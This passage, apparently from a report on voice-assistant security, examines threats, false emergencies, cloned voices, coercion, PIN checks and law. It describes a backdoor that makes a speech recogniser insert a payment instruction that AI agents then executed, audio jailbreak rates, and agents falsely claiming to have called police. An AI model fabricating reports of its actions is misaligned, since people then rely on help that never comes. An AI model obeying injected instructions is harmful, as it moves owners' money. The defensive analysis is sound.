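The main objection is that some attackers will carry out the threat anyway. They may not know about the policy or believe it, or they may be too angry to care. The owner, or the woman the attacker is holding, is then harmed under a policy that mostly protects other people. For some threats, that harm could be greater than the harm of yielding, since almost anyone would give up a $50 refund to prevent an injury.

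Oesterheld and colleagues explore a way to reduce this harm in bargaining between AI agents. The owner gives the agent a surrogate goal, so that it cares as much about preventing something harmless as about preventing a real harm. For example, it might treat a rival's threat to burn $100 of the rival's own money exactly like a threat to spend $100 on hostile advertisements. The rival can then make the harmless threat with the same chance of success, and the owner loses nothing if the agent refuses. This might suit a business negotiation, but it doesn't suit a front door that the owner wants kept shut, because the agent still gives in as often as before.

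When a speaker threatens to harm a third person unless the device opens the door, opening it is rarely the only way to help. The device can't judge whether the speaker is bluffing, but it can call the police in either case, and they can negotiate or intervene.

### When the emergency is real

A device that ignores every emergency it can't verify will eventually ignore a real one, and its refusals won't make emergencies such as fires less likely. This is the strongest reason to treat pleas differently from threats.

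Whether to open the door depends on how many of the claims are true. Let *r* be the share of claimed emergencies that are real, *b* the benefit of opening at once in a real one, and *h* the harm of opening for a liar. Opening does more good than harm on average when

*rb* > (1 − *r*)*h*, or *r* > *h* / (*b* + *h*)

Suppose *b* is 40 and *h* is 10, in any units. The device should open if more than 20% of claims are real. If a building gets ten such claims a year and eight are true, opening looks like the right policy. But once people learn that a story about a fire opens the door, liars will start using it. If they add 90 false claims a year, only 8% of claims are real, which is too few to justify the policy.

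The device can instead hand the decision to a person by connecting the speaker to the emergency services, the building's manager or the owner, who can ask questions, look through the door camera and open the door remotely. The benefit of opening at once, *b*, is then only the value of the minutes saved. If that reduces *b* from 40 to 2, the device should open the door by itself only if more than 83% of claims are real. In this example, it should hand over the decision even before any liars arrive.

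This reply is weakest when a delay of minutes matters and nobody answers. Owners can prepare for some of those cases by giving the device evidence that a speaker can't fake by talking. For example, a sounding smoke alarm is a much better reason to unlock the entrance than a voice on the intercom. People inside should also always be able to get out without the assistant's approval.

The device must also actually make the call. Agents in SEA often claimed to have done things they hadn't, such as calling the police. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 such false claims across the 160 Chinese tasks. For GLM-5, the extra safety rules reduced successful attacks but raised the number of false claims from 187 to 221. A person waiting for an ambulance that nobody has called is worse off than one who hears a plain refusal and dials the number. Ordinary software should place the call, and the assistant should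 announce it only after the software confirms it went through.

Whoever takes over can also be deceived. In one English conversation in SEA, an agent built on DeepSeek-v4 contacted all five people and services it could use to check a family emergency. Accomplices had gained control of every channel and confirmed the story, and the agent sent $6,550 in six payments. Emergency services are harder to impersonate, as long as the device dials a number stored in advance rather than one the caller supplies. They also don't need the owner's money or passwords, so an assistant can call for help and still refuse the transfer.

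## Cloned voices and owners who speak under threat

A voice assistant that rejects a stranger's pleas may still obey a stranger who sounds like its owner. Speaker recognition is meant to prevent this by checking whose voice made the request, but software can now copy a voice from a few seconds of audio, and an attacker can also force the real owner to speak.

### How a device compares two voices

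Speaker recognition software turns each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice and largely ignores the words. During set-up, the device stores an embedding of the owner's voice. It then computes a new embedding for each request and compares the two. *ReDimNet2+* (2026), which describes a recent speaker recognition model, uses a common measure called cosine similarity. With *e* for the stored list and *v* for the new one,

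similarity = (*e*₁*v*₁ + *e*₂*v*₂ + …) / (|*e*| |*v*|)

where |*e*| is the length of *e*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the stored list is (3, 4) and the new one is (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A voice with the list (4, −3) would score 0.

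The device accepts a speaker if their voice is similar enough to the owner's to reach a set threshold. Any threshold causes some errors, because nobody sounds exactly the same twice and some strangers sound like the owner. Lowering it makes the device mistake strangers for the owner more often (false acceptance), while raising it makes the device turn the owner away more often (false rejection).

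Kim (2026), in *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization*, measured both errors with second recordings of 103 people and 6,000 pairs of recordings by different people. The last column shows how often cloned voices passed:

| Threshold | Owners rejected | Strangers accepted | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.302 | 0% | 5% | 89.1% |
| 0.410 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 51.7% |
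| 0.527 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 11.6% |

At the lowest threshold, the device would almost never refuse a request from a family that makes 2,000 a year, but it would accept one stranger in 20 as the owner. At the highest, it would accept only one stranger in 1,000, but it would refuse about 98 of the family's 2,000 requests. The 103 people made their recordings in a studio, so a smart speaker in a noisy kitchen would probably make more mistakes.

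The choice of model also affects how often a device rejects its owner. In *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026), when the threshold let through one stranger in 1,000, one model accepted 94.9% of genuine voices and another accepted only 45.3%. A device owner using the second model would have to repeat more than half of all requests.

### Why clones pass the check

In Kim's test, recordings of two different people had an average similarity of 0.10, while two recordings of the same person typically scored 0.68. That leaves plenty of room for a threshold between them, but cloned voices averaged 0.42, within that gap.

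These were fairly weak clones. Kim made them with a speech synthesiser whose developers had released ten ready-made voices but withheld the part that copies new ones. Kim copied 147 voices anyway, using one recording of 3 to 16 seconds for each and about 90 seconds of computing time. The acceptance rates are also based on each clone's average over 100 sentences, whereas an attacker could choose the sentences that scored best.

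In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers, using three freely available programs and 20 minutes of speech from each person. They set the similarity threshold so that only one stranger in 10,000 would pass. The clones still passed 43.1%, 56.2% or 82.7% of the time, depending on the program. The most successful clones had an average similarity of 0.68, within the 0.6 to 0.8 range the researchers give for two real recordings of the same person. A threshold high enough to stop those clones would also reject many owners.

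Hong and colleagues describe their target as a commercial system, but they tested a published model that they had trained themselves. A bank's system may have further defences, but one that relied on voice similarity alone would have the same problem, because a good clone produces nearly the same numbers as the customer's voice.

In *Inquesto Score* (2026), a test for voice agents, the authentication tool compares only the caller's first utterance with the enrolled voice. A real service that did the same would not detect somebody else taking over the call later. Checking again when the caller asks for something risky would be safer, although a clone might pass the second check too.

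### Detecting synthetic speech

A separate program can try to judge whether a voice came from a person or a synthesiser. Researchers usually report its equal error rate, which is the share of fake voices it misses when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags the same share of real ones. Random guessing would give an equal error rate of 50%.

Results from 2025 and 2026 range from nearly perfect to little better than guessing. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 3.60% on ASVspoof 5, a large public collection of real and fake speech. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) quotes a 2025 comparison that included a leading commercial detector. Sharma and Wang (2026), in *VoxENES 2026*, tested eight published detectors on ten speech generators, most of them released in 2025, and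 the best had an overall equal error rate of 28.98%. Each detector's results depended heavily on the recordings:

| Study | Favourable conditions | Difficult conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* | 0.48% (easiest type of fake) | 7.74% (hardest type) |
| *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* | under 0.1% (clean recordings) | 15.14% (distorted Mandarin speech) |
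| Hong and colleagues | 0.83% (fakes from the generators used in training) | 24.84% (fakes from eight other generators) |
| Sharma and Wang, best detector | 17.4% (strong white noise) | 48.4% (MP3 compression) |

Detectors apparently learn the traces left by particular generators, so they often miss fakes from a new one. Four of the eight detectors that Sharma and Wang tested had error rates of 47% or more. These detectors had not been trained on the new generators, and a bank's detector would be in the same position on the day a new cloning program comes out. One result may be unreliable because the researchers added noise only to the fake recordings, so the detectors may have identified the fakes by the noise.

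Other tests are more encouraging. The best model in *DetectZoo* (2026) had an error rate of 1.20% on In-the-Wild, an older collection of real-world recordings. Hong and colleagues found that background noise raised their detector's error rate from 0.83% to 16.24%, but training on noisy examples lowered the rate to 2.55%. Regular retraining helps, although a detector will always be weakest against the newest clones.

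Even a good detector raises many false alarms when clones are rare. If a bank took 10,000 genuine calls a day and one from a clone, an error rate of 3.60% would mean about 360 false alarms a day, and 28.98% would mean about 2,900. The bank could ask those callers for a second proof of identity, but it could not reasonably hang up on them.

People are worse than good detectors at telling fake voices from real ones. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game. The players correctly identified 71.2% of the fake voices and 64.1% of the real ones. The researchers' own detector was right 94.5% of the time, but this figure may be too high because they trained it partly on public recordings. In a similar game in 2021, players recognised 72.7% of the real voices. People have become more suspicious of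 real voices without getting better at spotting fakes, so a relative who phones in a real emergency may be less likely to be believed.

*Can You Tell It's AI?*, by Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), describes a smaller experiment using scripts like those of telephone fraudsters. In it, 22 listeners heard 16 clips, half of them synthetic, and correctly judged whether the voice was human or synthetic only 37.5% of the time. The experiment used just four scripts, two human speakers and two synthetic voices, so the exact figure means little. The synthetic voices were also generic, not clones of people the listeners knew.

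### The €95 million Fideuram fraud

The listeners in these experiments knew that some voices were fake, but Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, apparently had no such warning. In February 2026 he received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Carlo Messina, chief executive of the parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. According to Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026), the message asked for urgent transfers from Fideuram's treasury to stop a foreign deal from collapsing.

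Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) describes what followed, citing two unnamed sources. A caller who sounded like a senior partner at a well-known law firm confirmed the instruction. The sources said the callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. Molesini told his finance department to arrange transfers, mostly to accounts in China and Hong Kong, and €95 million ($108 million) left the bank. Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted other banks and the authorities, who recovered about €53 million. The sources said about €36 million was still missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment.

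The case shows how a cloned voice can support false urgency. The message set a deadline and the call seemed to confirm it independently, but the fraudsters controlled both. The accomplices in the previous section who vouched for a false family emergency gave similar false confirmation. Because the fraudsters deceived a person rather than a device, the case is not evidence about how well speaker recognition works.

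Nobody can tell from this case how much the voice itself contributed, since a convincing human impersonator might also have succeeded. But fraudsters had already done something similar in 2025. Reuters reports that they copied an Italian minister's voice and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad. The money was later recovered.

A voice agent for company payments could receive the same call. Even perfect recognition of the lawyer's voice would be the wrong test, because a lawyer has no authority to move a bank's money. Molesini presumably did have that authority and gave the order himself, so he would have passed a voice check.

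### A backdoor that the owner's voice sets off

An attacker can also make the owner's real voice trigger a request that the owner never made. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) did this in *You Are the Trigger* by giving the speech recogniser a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. Most earlier audio backdoors needed the attacker to play or add a special sound. Here the trigger is one person's ordinary speech, and the model works more or less normally for everyone else.

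The attacker has to change the model before the victim uses it, for example as a dishonest supplier or employee. The researchers first trained speech recognisers to tell speakers apart, then trained the recognisers on recordings of the target with false transcripts, mixed with correctly transcribed recordings of other people. Two minutes of real speech from the target and 18 minutes from a voice clone were enough.

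A cascade may not be immune even though its transcript doesn't show who spoke, because the recogniser produces the transcript from internal numbers that still carry information about the voice. Krčo and colleagues could pick out their target from those numbers with about 98% accuracy.

In the first test, the altered model had to replace whatever the target said with a fixed phrase. When the target was the British actor Judi Dench, an altered version of the widely used speech recogniser Whisper did this for 90.2% of new recordings of her and 1.7% of recordings of other people. For four other actors as targets, the success rate ranged from 49.9% to 67.7%.

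In a more dangerous test, Whisper transcribed Dench's words and, 93.2% of the time, added an instruction to transfer $5,000. The researchers then gave these transcripts to AI agents in a simulated bank. Claude Haiku made the transfer in 47.9% of cases and Claude Opus in 82.3%, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet in between. Across both steps, about 45% to 77% of the target's utterances would have led to a payment, depending on the model. Even at the lower rate, five requests would give about a 95% chance of at least one transfer (1 − 0.55⁵), if the outcomes were independent.

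Speaker recognition doesn't help here because the speaker really is the owner. In the formula from the first section, *s* and *d* are correct, but the attacker has changed *u*, the requested operation. The agents also had little to indicate that the instruction was false, since it arrived as part of the user's own message.

A confirmation prompt from trusted code, such as "Send $5,000?", would help, but the same recogniser might also process the owner's answer. In another test, Krčo and colleagues trained Whisper to reverse the meaning of the target's sentences by adding or removing a "not", which worked 35% of the time. A similar backdoor could perhaps turn a spoken "no" into a "yes". For large payments, the owner should therefore confirm on a phone screen or keypad, which bypasses the recogniser.

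The attack also has limits that make it easier to prevent or notice:

- Further training on clean recordings almost removed the backdoor from Whisper, leaving a success rate of at most 2.3%, even without recordings of the target. It worked less well on an audio language model, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, where one set of clean recordings reduced the average only from about 46% to 32%.
- Whisper's transcripts got worse for everyone. On one standard test, its word error rate doubled from 6.7% to 13.2%.
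- Similar voices sometimes set the backdoor off. When the target was Naomi Watts, this happened with 10.9% of recordings by the speakers who sounded most like her.
- Telephone-quality sound reduced the success rate for Dench from 90.2% to 53.2% on average, though the result varied greatly from one training run to the next.

Disguising the voice before it reaches the recogniser is less dependable. It nearly stopped the original backdoor, but when the researchers included disguised recordings in the training, the backdoor worked on 53% to 99% of disguised recordings. Before connecting a downloaded speech recogniser to payments, a company should therefore check where it came from and, if it is a model like Whisper, retrain it on the company's own recordings.

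### Threats through Ring cameras

In the cases so far, attackers used sound to control devices, but intruders have also used devices to threaten their owners. In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Ring, Amazon's maker of home cameras and doorbells. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that attackers broke into the accounts of about 55,000 US customers between January 2019 and March 2020.

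The intruders used passwords that were stolen from other websites or guessed through many attempts, so they did not need to imitate anyone's voice. According to the FTC, a researcher had told Ring that he could guess his own password after 1,000 tries without anyone noticing. In at least 910 accounts, the intruders took further actions after logging in, such as watching live or stored video. Many then spoke to people through the cameras' built-in speakers.

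One intruder told a person that he had killed their mother, adding, "Tonight you die". Others shouted racist slurs at children and physically threatened an 87-year-old woman in an assisted living facility. At least one threatened to harm a family unless they paid a ransom in Bitcoin. The complaint doesn't state whether the family paid. Another intruder told a woman that her device would self-destruct after a countdown, and she unplugged it before the countdown ended.

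These threats probably seemed more credible because they came from inside the house. A camera lets an intruder describe what the victim is wearing or doing, but this doesn't prove that the intruder is nearby. An intruder could also use the camera to give commands to a smart speaker in the same room, much as a television can, though the complaint describes no such case.

Ring began offering two-factor authentication, such as a texted code, in May 2019, but fewer than 2% of customers used it that year. The FTC blamed Ring for not encouraging customers to use it and for letting one internet address make thousands of login attempts per second. Ring employees had written in an internal document that attackers would look elsewhere if the company could slow them down.

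The FTC announced that the settlement required Ring to pay $5.8 million and introduce multi-factor authentication for customers and employees. The FTC later sent 117,044 customers refunds totalling more than $5.6 million, or about $48 each. The complaint's allegations were not proven at trial. Still, a second proof of identity is a sound defence against stolen passwords, though it works far better against strangers than against somebody who lives in the house.

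### Partners who control shared devices

An abusive partner may have set up the devices, own the main account and have their voice enrolled, so they may not need to break in. From another city, they could still watch a camera, unlock a door, turn off the heating or speak through a smart speaker. If they use their own account, the device registers an authorised person making an allowed request, so *a* and *a\** are both 1 under its own policy.

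The FTC's complaint against Ring alleges that in May 2018 a Ring employee told a customer's ex-husband about her video recordings without her consent. The employee may have assumed that a husband had a right to know. Makers should not let staff or voice agents infer such a right from a claimed family relationship.

Stronger identity checks can make this kind of abuse worse. If the codes for two-factor authentication go to the abuser's phone, the other partner can't get into the account to remove the abuser. If the account owner decides whose voice to enrol, they can stop their partner from using the lock or the thermostat. Activity logs may help a victim prove what happened, but they also let the abuser follow the victim's movements.

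Each adult in the home needs to be able to see who can control it and to use essential functions without the account owner's permission. Manual controls for doors, heating and lights are the simplest protection, since no remote user can disable them. Removing an abuser's access is harder to do safely, because if a camera suddenly disconnects, the abuser may realize that the victim is about to leave. A device can't determine when that is safe, so it should let the victim choose when to send warnings or make everyone log in again.

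### A hidden signal from the owner

If a robber forces an owner to say "unlock the door", identity checks don't help, because the speaker really is the owner. The device could check the voice for fear, but the voice agents that Bartelds and colleagues tested rarely acted on it. Owners may also sound calm under threat, or frightened for some other reason.

A duress code is a second PIN that seems to work like the normal one but silently calls for help. In the formula, it adds the missing information about the threat to the circumstances, *c*. A device that relies only on the owner's voice gives the owner no way to send this signal, because the owner says the same "yes" whether or not they are being forced.

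The device has to respond to the duress code exactly as it does to the normal code. If the duress code leaves the door locked or causes a suspicious delay, the robber may hurt the owner. For a door, this usually means letting the robber in while help is coming. For a payment, the bank can show the transfer as complete but hold the money, though this fails if an accomplice is watching the receiving account.

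Robbers may know that duress codes exist and demand "the real one", but they can't tell which code they were given if the device hides the difference well. A spoken code is harder to keep secret, since visitors and family members may hear it. A phrase that sounds like part of an ordinary request could work better, but people might say it by accident.

False alarms could become a serious problem. Suppose 100,000 homes each use a PIN five times a day, and people enter the duress code by mistake once in every million uses. There would be about 183 false alarms a year. If ten owners a year really used the code under threat, about 95% of the alarms would be false, and the police might stop treating them as urgent. Owners can reduce mistakes by choosing a code very different from their normal PIN, but they also have to remember it while somebody is threatening them.

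A duress code works best in a robbery by a stranger. It works less well against an abusive partner, who may have chosen the code or may see the alert in a shared log. The alert should go to someone the victim has chosen and should not appear anywhere in the shared account.

### Delays and spending limits

A robber with a knife can almost certainly make the owner obey, so the remaining options are to reduce what the robber gains with a spending limit or make the robbery harder with a delay. With a delay, the robber has to control the owner for longer or leave before the money moves.

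Both measures fail if the owner can switch them off immediately, since the robber will order the owner to do so. Raising a limit or shortening a delay should take a day or more, while lowering a limit or cancelling a payment should take effect at once. The limit also has to apply to the whole account. If the assistant can spend only $200 but the owner's banking app can send $20,000, the robber will demand the phone and use the app instead.

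The Fideuram case is some evidence for delaying payments. The bank noticed the irregularities quickly, and the authorities recovered more than half the money, but the rest had already passed through several accounts and into cryptocurrency. If the bank had held the first large payment to each new foreign account for 24 hours, its staff might have stopped the transfers before the money left. This is only one case, though, and a patient fraudster could have invented a reason to wait.

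How much the delay inconveniences honest customers depends on which payments it covers. Holding every payment would make an assistant useless for buying lunch. Holding only large payments to new recipients would affect few purchases, though it could hurt someone who urgently needs to pay a hospital. A bank employee could release such a payment early after checking with the hospital directly.

Delays work badly for doors. An owner standing in the rain won't wait an hour to get in, and a delay on the way out could be deadly in a fire. Delays work better for changes with lasting effects, such as adding a new user to a lock. Even then, a longer delay may keep a hostage in danger longer, and an abusive partner can usually wait until it ends.

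### A second approver

The largest payments can require approval from a second person in another place. This protects against cloned voices as well as threats, because the attacker has to deceive or coerce two people. It helps only if the second person checks the request. If a false request fools each approver 10% of the time, independently of each other, it fools both 1% of the time. If the second approver just trusts the first, it fools both 10% of the time.

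At Fideuram, the chairman gave the order, the finance department carried it out, and the supposed lawyer seemed to confirm it. A proper second approver would have phoned Messina on a number the bank already had and asked whether he wanted the transfers. The payment system should also show the approver the real recipient and amount, and should not let the first person choose the approver.

A threatened owner may beg the second approver to agree, so the approver needs a way to hold the payment without the attacker knowing. It would be safer for the system to report that approval is pending than to announce a refusal. The approver can then call the police.

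At home, the obvious second approver is often the owner's partner. This may work well for an elderly person whom telephone fraudsters keep calling, but in an abusive relationship it would give the abuser a veto over the victim's money, including the money needed to leave. Owners should be able to choose a friend, a relative or the bank instead, and to change that choice without the previous approver's consent. A robber could exploit this too, so the change should take effect only after a delay.

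## Safeguards in today's assistants

Few owners are likely to set up a second approver or a payment delay themselves, so most depend on the safeguards built into their assistant. Amazon and Google both require more than a voice to open a door, but Amazon leaves owners to switch on most of the protections for purchases.

### Unlocking a door

Alexa can't unlock doors by voice until the owner sets this up. According to the lock maker Schlage, the owner has to enter a password in the Alexa app, switch the feature on and choose a four-digit PIN, which Alexa then asks for. Solity (2026), another lock maker, describes the same PIN requirement. The requirement dates from the feature's launch in 2018, when Consumer Reports noted that Alexa could already lock many doors but that unlocking them raised different security problems.

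A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so a stranger with three random guesses has a 0.03% chance of finding the right one. The real chance is higher because many people choose a birth year or an obvious sequence.

Google sets out its rules in Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a guide for companies that connect their products to Google Assistant, the assistant that Gemini is replacing. To get certified, a company must require a PIN for unlocking a lock, for opening a door, garage, gate or window, and for disarming an alarm. The same goes for switching a camera on or off and for restarting a router. With a lock, the check works like this:

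1. The assistant sends the lock maker's software an instruction to unlock the door.
2. The software holds back and replies that it needs a PIN.
3. The assistant asks the speaker for the code.
4. It sends the instruction again, this time with the digits it heard.
5. The software checks the digits and either unlocks the door or reports a failure. After too many failures, it can have the assistant refer the speaker to the lock's own app.

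The lock maker's ordinary software checks the PIN before unlocking the door, so the assistant's language model doesn't need access to the correct PIN. Even someone who completely manipulated the model couldn't open the door without the PIN, for the same reason that query-only access protected customer records in the simulated bank. Companies can also make the check depend on circumstances. In one of Google's examples, the lock requires a code only when the owner's electronic key fob isn't near the door.

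Google advises against using a spoken "yes" to protect security devices. It does require one in Japan for changing an air conditioner's temperature, a case in which a mistake is more likely than an attack.

The actions that need a PIN are mostly ones that could help someone burgle or spy on a home. Opening shutters isn't on the list, which may be why the calendar invitations described earlier could open them in a Tel Aviv apartment without anyone entering a code. Turning on an oven isn't on the list either, although Google's home assistant can preheat one. A stranger could do more damage by turning on an oven than by switching off a camera. Companies can add a PIN to any device, but Google doesn't require one for actions outside the list.

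On phones, Gemini is stricter than the assistant it replaces. According to Google, the Gemini app can't unlock a door or complete any security action that needs a PIN. Instead, it opens the Google Home app or gives a link to it, and the user has to complete the action by hand. Gemini can still control lights, heating, blinds and washing machines, and it can do some things on a locked phone if the owner allows it. Apple has traditionally taken a middle course with Siri, which opens a door only after the owner unlocks the iPhone.

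The lock maker Nuki tells its customers that Google Home currently can't lock or unlock their doors by voice because of the switch to Gemini and the PIN requirement. Google's list of requests for its home assistant includes locking the doors, so the limit on locking may apply only to some locks, or Nuki's page may be out of date.

Some owners dislike the stricter rule of refusing every request to unlock a door. On the Google Nest Community forum, one had put the old Google Assistant back on a phone and a watch until Gemini caught up. Another wanted to open the garage by voice while riding a motorcycle and called PIN support a must-have. The rule stops attackers, but the people it annoys may go back to an older product. Smart speaker owners can't, because Google does not let a home return to Google Assistant after switching to Gemini.

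### Buying, booking and looking through the cameras

Amazon still offers the two restrictions on voice shopping that it offered in 2017. Users can turn voice purchasing off (Amazon, *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off*) or require a four-digit code (Amazon, *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa*). They can also limit orders to voices that Alexa recognises (Amazon, *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*).

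The voice restriction doesn't cover digital purchases, such as Kindle books, audiobooks and films, or anything bought through Amazon Pay. A visitor whose voice Alexa doesn't recognize might therefore be unable to order a toaster but still able to buy a film.

When Alexa+ books a table or a ride through an outside service, the service emails a confirmation after the order, according to Amazon's *How Third-Party Services Work with Alexa+*. The owner can then cancel a reservation for a later day, but the email is no substitute for approving the order beforehand, and it comes too late if a taxi has already arrived.

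PPC Land's *Amazon makes its AI assistant free for Prime members in subscription gambit* reports that a customer can set a target price for a product, and Alexa+ will buy it with the default payment method once the price falls to that level. The purchase may happen long after the request, while the customer is asleep, so any check on who is asking and whether they are allowed to spend the money has to happen when someone sets the target.

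On Amazon's earbuds and smart glasses, the previous Alexa can be set to refuse to discuss the owner's contacts, shopping, location or smart home while the phone is locked. Amazon's *Set Up Lock Screen Security with Alexa* warns that this setting isn't available with Alexa+. Like Amazon, Google lost a safeguard when it moved to an assistant built on a language model. Google responded by blocking the risky action on phones, while Amazon's notice mentions no replacement.

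Google's home speakers use speaker recognition mainly for privacy. The person who manages the household can limit searches of the cameras' video history to recognised voices, or let guests and children search it too. Continued Conversation, which lets people skip the wake word, works for everyone, including guests, once somebody has turned it on (Google, 2026). However, Google says it has also improved the software that ignores background chatter.

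| Action | Without extra settings | What the owner can switch on |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door with Alexa | Not possible by voice | Voice unlocking, with a spoken four-digit PIN |
| Buy from Amazon with Alexa | No voice code and no limit to recognised voices | A four-digit code, a limit to recognised voices, or a complete block |
| Book through a service linked to Alexa+ | Confirmation email after the order | The owner decides which services to link |
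| Unlock a door with Gemini on a phone | Not possible; Gemini hands over to the Google Home app | Nothing |
| Control lights or blinds with Gemini on a phone | Possible once the owner connects Google Home | Use of Gemini on a locked phone |
| Unlock a certified lock with Google Assistant | Spoken PIN | Depends on the lock maker |

Amazon and Google restrict unlocking and disarming more than locking and arming. Alexa could lock doors before it could unlock them, and Google Assistant needs a PIN to disarm an alarm but not to arm it. In January 2026, Google let home automations arm a security system but noted that they could not yet disarm one. This is sensible because a stranger who unlocks a door may cause a burglary rather than just a nuisance.

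### What developers tell their models about pressure

When a request doesn't require a PIN, its success depends partly on how the developer trained the language model to respond to pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents about how their models should behave.

For work among several AI agents, Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, tells its Claude models to be sceptical of appeals to special authority or urgency, and often to treat them as a reason to report a concern. If an agent passes on an approval that it had no power to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, which may be false. The same reasoning applies when a visitor tells a door assistant that the owner said to let them in.

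The constitution also distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should follow, such as its users, from everyone and everything else in a conversation. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note of them without obeying them. A stranger's shout would also count as information, and it might be important. Claude should direct people to emergency services when a life is at risk, regardless of what a company that uses Claude has told it.

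OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions as described earlier, with outside material at the bottom, and tells models not to let a lower-ranked message change how they read a higher-ranked rule. Its examples of arguments that should not work include a claim that thousands of people will die unless the model complies.

These rules are easier to apply to typing than to speech. In a typed chat, the user's words arrive separately from the web page or email they want to discuss. A microphone picks up the owner, a guest, the television and a stranger in the street through the same channel. Unless the device labels the voices, the model will probably receive the stranger's words as the user's, and even a model that follows the rules perfectly will give them the user's authority. The *SEA* experiments with injected instructions showed that models don't follow the rules perfectly.

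Developers have published little about how their voice models respond to a frightened or threatening speaker. For the GPT-4o system card, a 2024 safety report, OpenAI tested whether the model would refuse to identify people by their voices. It also turned written test requests into synthetic speech, and the model avoided unsafe answers 93% of the time, compared with 95% for text. OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic speech might not represent the ways people really talk, such as differences in intonation, which PJ-Break later exploited. Alibaba's 2026 report on its real-time voice model doesn't single out tone either.

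### How the defences compare

Safety instructions can also come from the company that builds a product on a model. In their May 2026 review of audio jailbreaks, Feng and colleagues compared such instructions with a separate screening model called VoiceShield. The results for 20 versions of a request in different voices and languages appeared earlier, in the discussion of tone. The review also tested four other attacks on the same ten open models:

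| | No safeguard | VoiceShield | Safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak spoken openly | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Request inside a story or role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request hidden among harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Up to 20 edited recordings (pitch, noise, echo) | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Average, including the 20 voices and languages | 28.0% | 19.0% | 7.7% |
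| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The review's own averages are lower, at 24.5%, 16.5% and 6.4%, because they also count harmful requests that nobody had disguised.

VoiceShield almost eliminated openly spoken jailbreaks, probably because their wording is recognisable. It stopped them more reliably than plain harmful requests, 4.4% of which still succeeded. But it did little against requests buried in harmless material, and it nearly doubled the share of harmless requests that the models refused. The safety instructions protected better against every attack except openly spoken jailbreaks, but they also caused the many false refusals already described.

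Neither safeguard would make a device noticeably slower. VoiceShield took 0.14 seconds to check a request. When all ten models refused a request, the average wait fell from 2.8 to 2.0 seconds, because a blocked request never reaches the main model. When all ten answered, the average wait rose from 6.3 to 6.6 seconds.

The safety instructions seemed to cut the wait for an answer to 4.5 seconds, but this figure comes from only two requests. Without the instructions, all ten models had answered 23 requests. The wait may have been shorter because the remaining two requests needed shorter answers.

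The review also found that putting a request in a story took about 12 seconds, including the model's reply, while preparing and trying 20 voices took about 75 seconds. An attacker could do either during a phone call. A limit of three attempts would considerably weaken the voice attack, which needs many tries, but would do little against the story attack, which has a 37.6% success rate with a single attempt.

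Feng and colleagues sent the recordings directly to the models and did not test any commercial assistant. They also measured harmful answers, not actions. The comparison is therefore more useful for choosing between types of safeguard than for predicting how often somebody could fool a particular smart speaker. It gives no reason to replace a PIN with either safeguard, since a PIN works whether or not a request sounds harmful.

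### What the law requires

The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is its main law on the security of connected products. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours of learning about it. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, when products will need secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access, and makers will have to fix vulnerabilities for at least five years in most cases.

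The Act classes smart-home assistants, smart locks and security cameras as important products. Their makers will have to follow recognised technical standards or bring in an outside assessor, whereas makers of most other products can do their own assessments.

In the meantime, the EU applies security rules under its older Radio Equipment Directive. Since August 2025, internet-connected wireless products have had to protect personal data, and products that can transfer money have had to include protection against fraud.

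In the United Kingdom, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure regime has applied since 29 April 2024. It has three main requirements for consumer products such as smart speakers:

- Makers can't use the same default password on every device, or one that is easy to guess.
- They must publish a way to report security problems.
- They must state how long the product will receive security updates.

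The ban on shared passwords addresses one common way into a device, but spoken commands don't require a password. A smart speaker that meets all three requirements could still open the garage for anyone who asks.

Neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor the UK regime has a specific rule about manipulation by speech. The Act's general duty to prevent unauthorised access could cover some cases. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and the weakness that let DARKNAVY take full control of a robot's computer with a spoken sentence would almost certainly qualify. A door assistant that acts on a false story about a fire is a harder case, because the maker could argue that the software worked as designed and that a person lied to it. No court appears to have ruled on the question yet.

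Voice agents at call centres mostly fall outside both laws, which regulate products people buy, not services they phone. The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to resist inputs designed to make them fail, but an ordinary smart speaker isn't normally in that class. The Act's ban on some AI systems that manipulate people doesn't cover people's attempts to manipulate an AI system. Criminal laws against unauthorised access to computers may apply to the attacker, but they don't require the maker to build a safer device.

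### A stranger at the window

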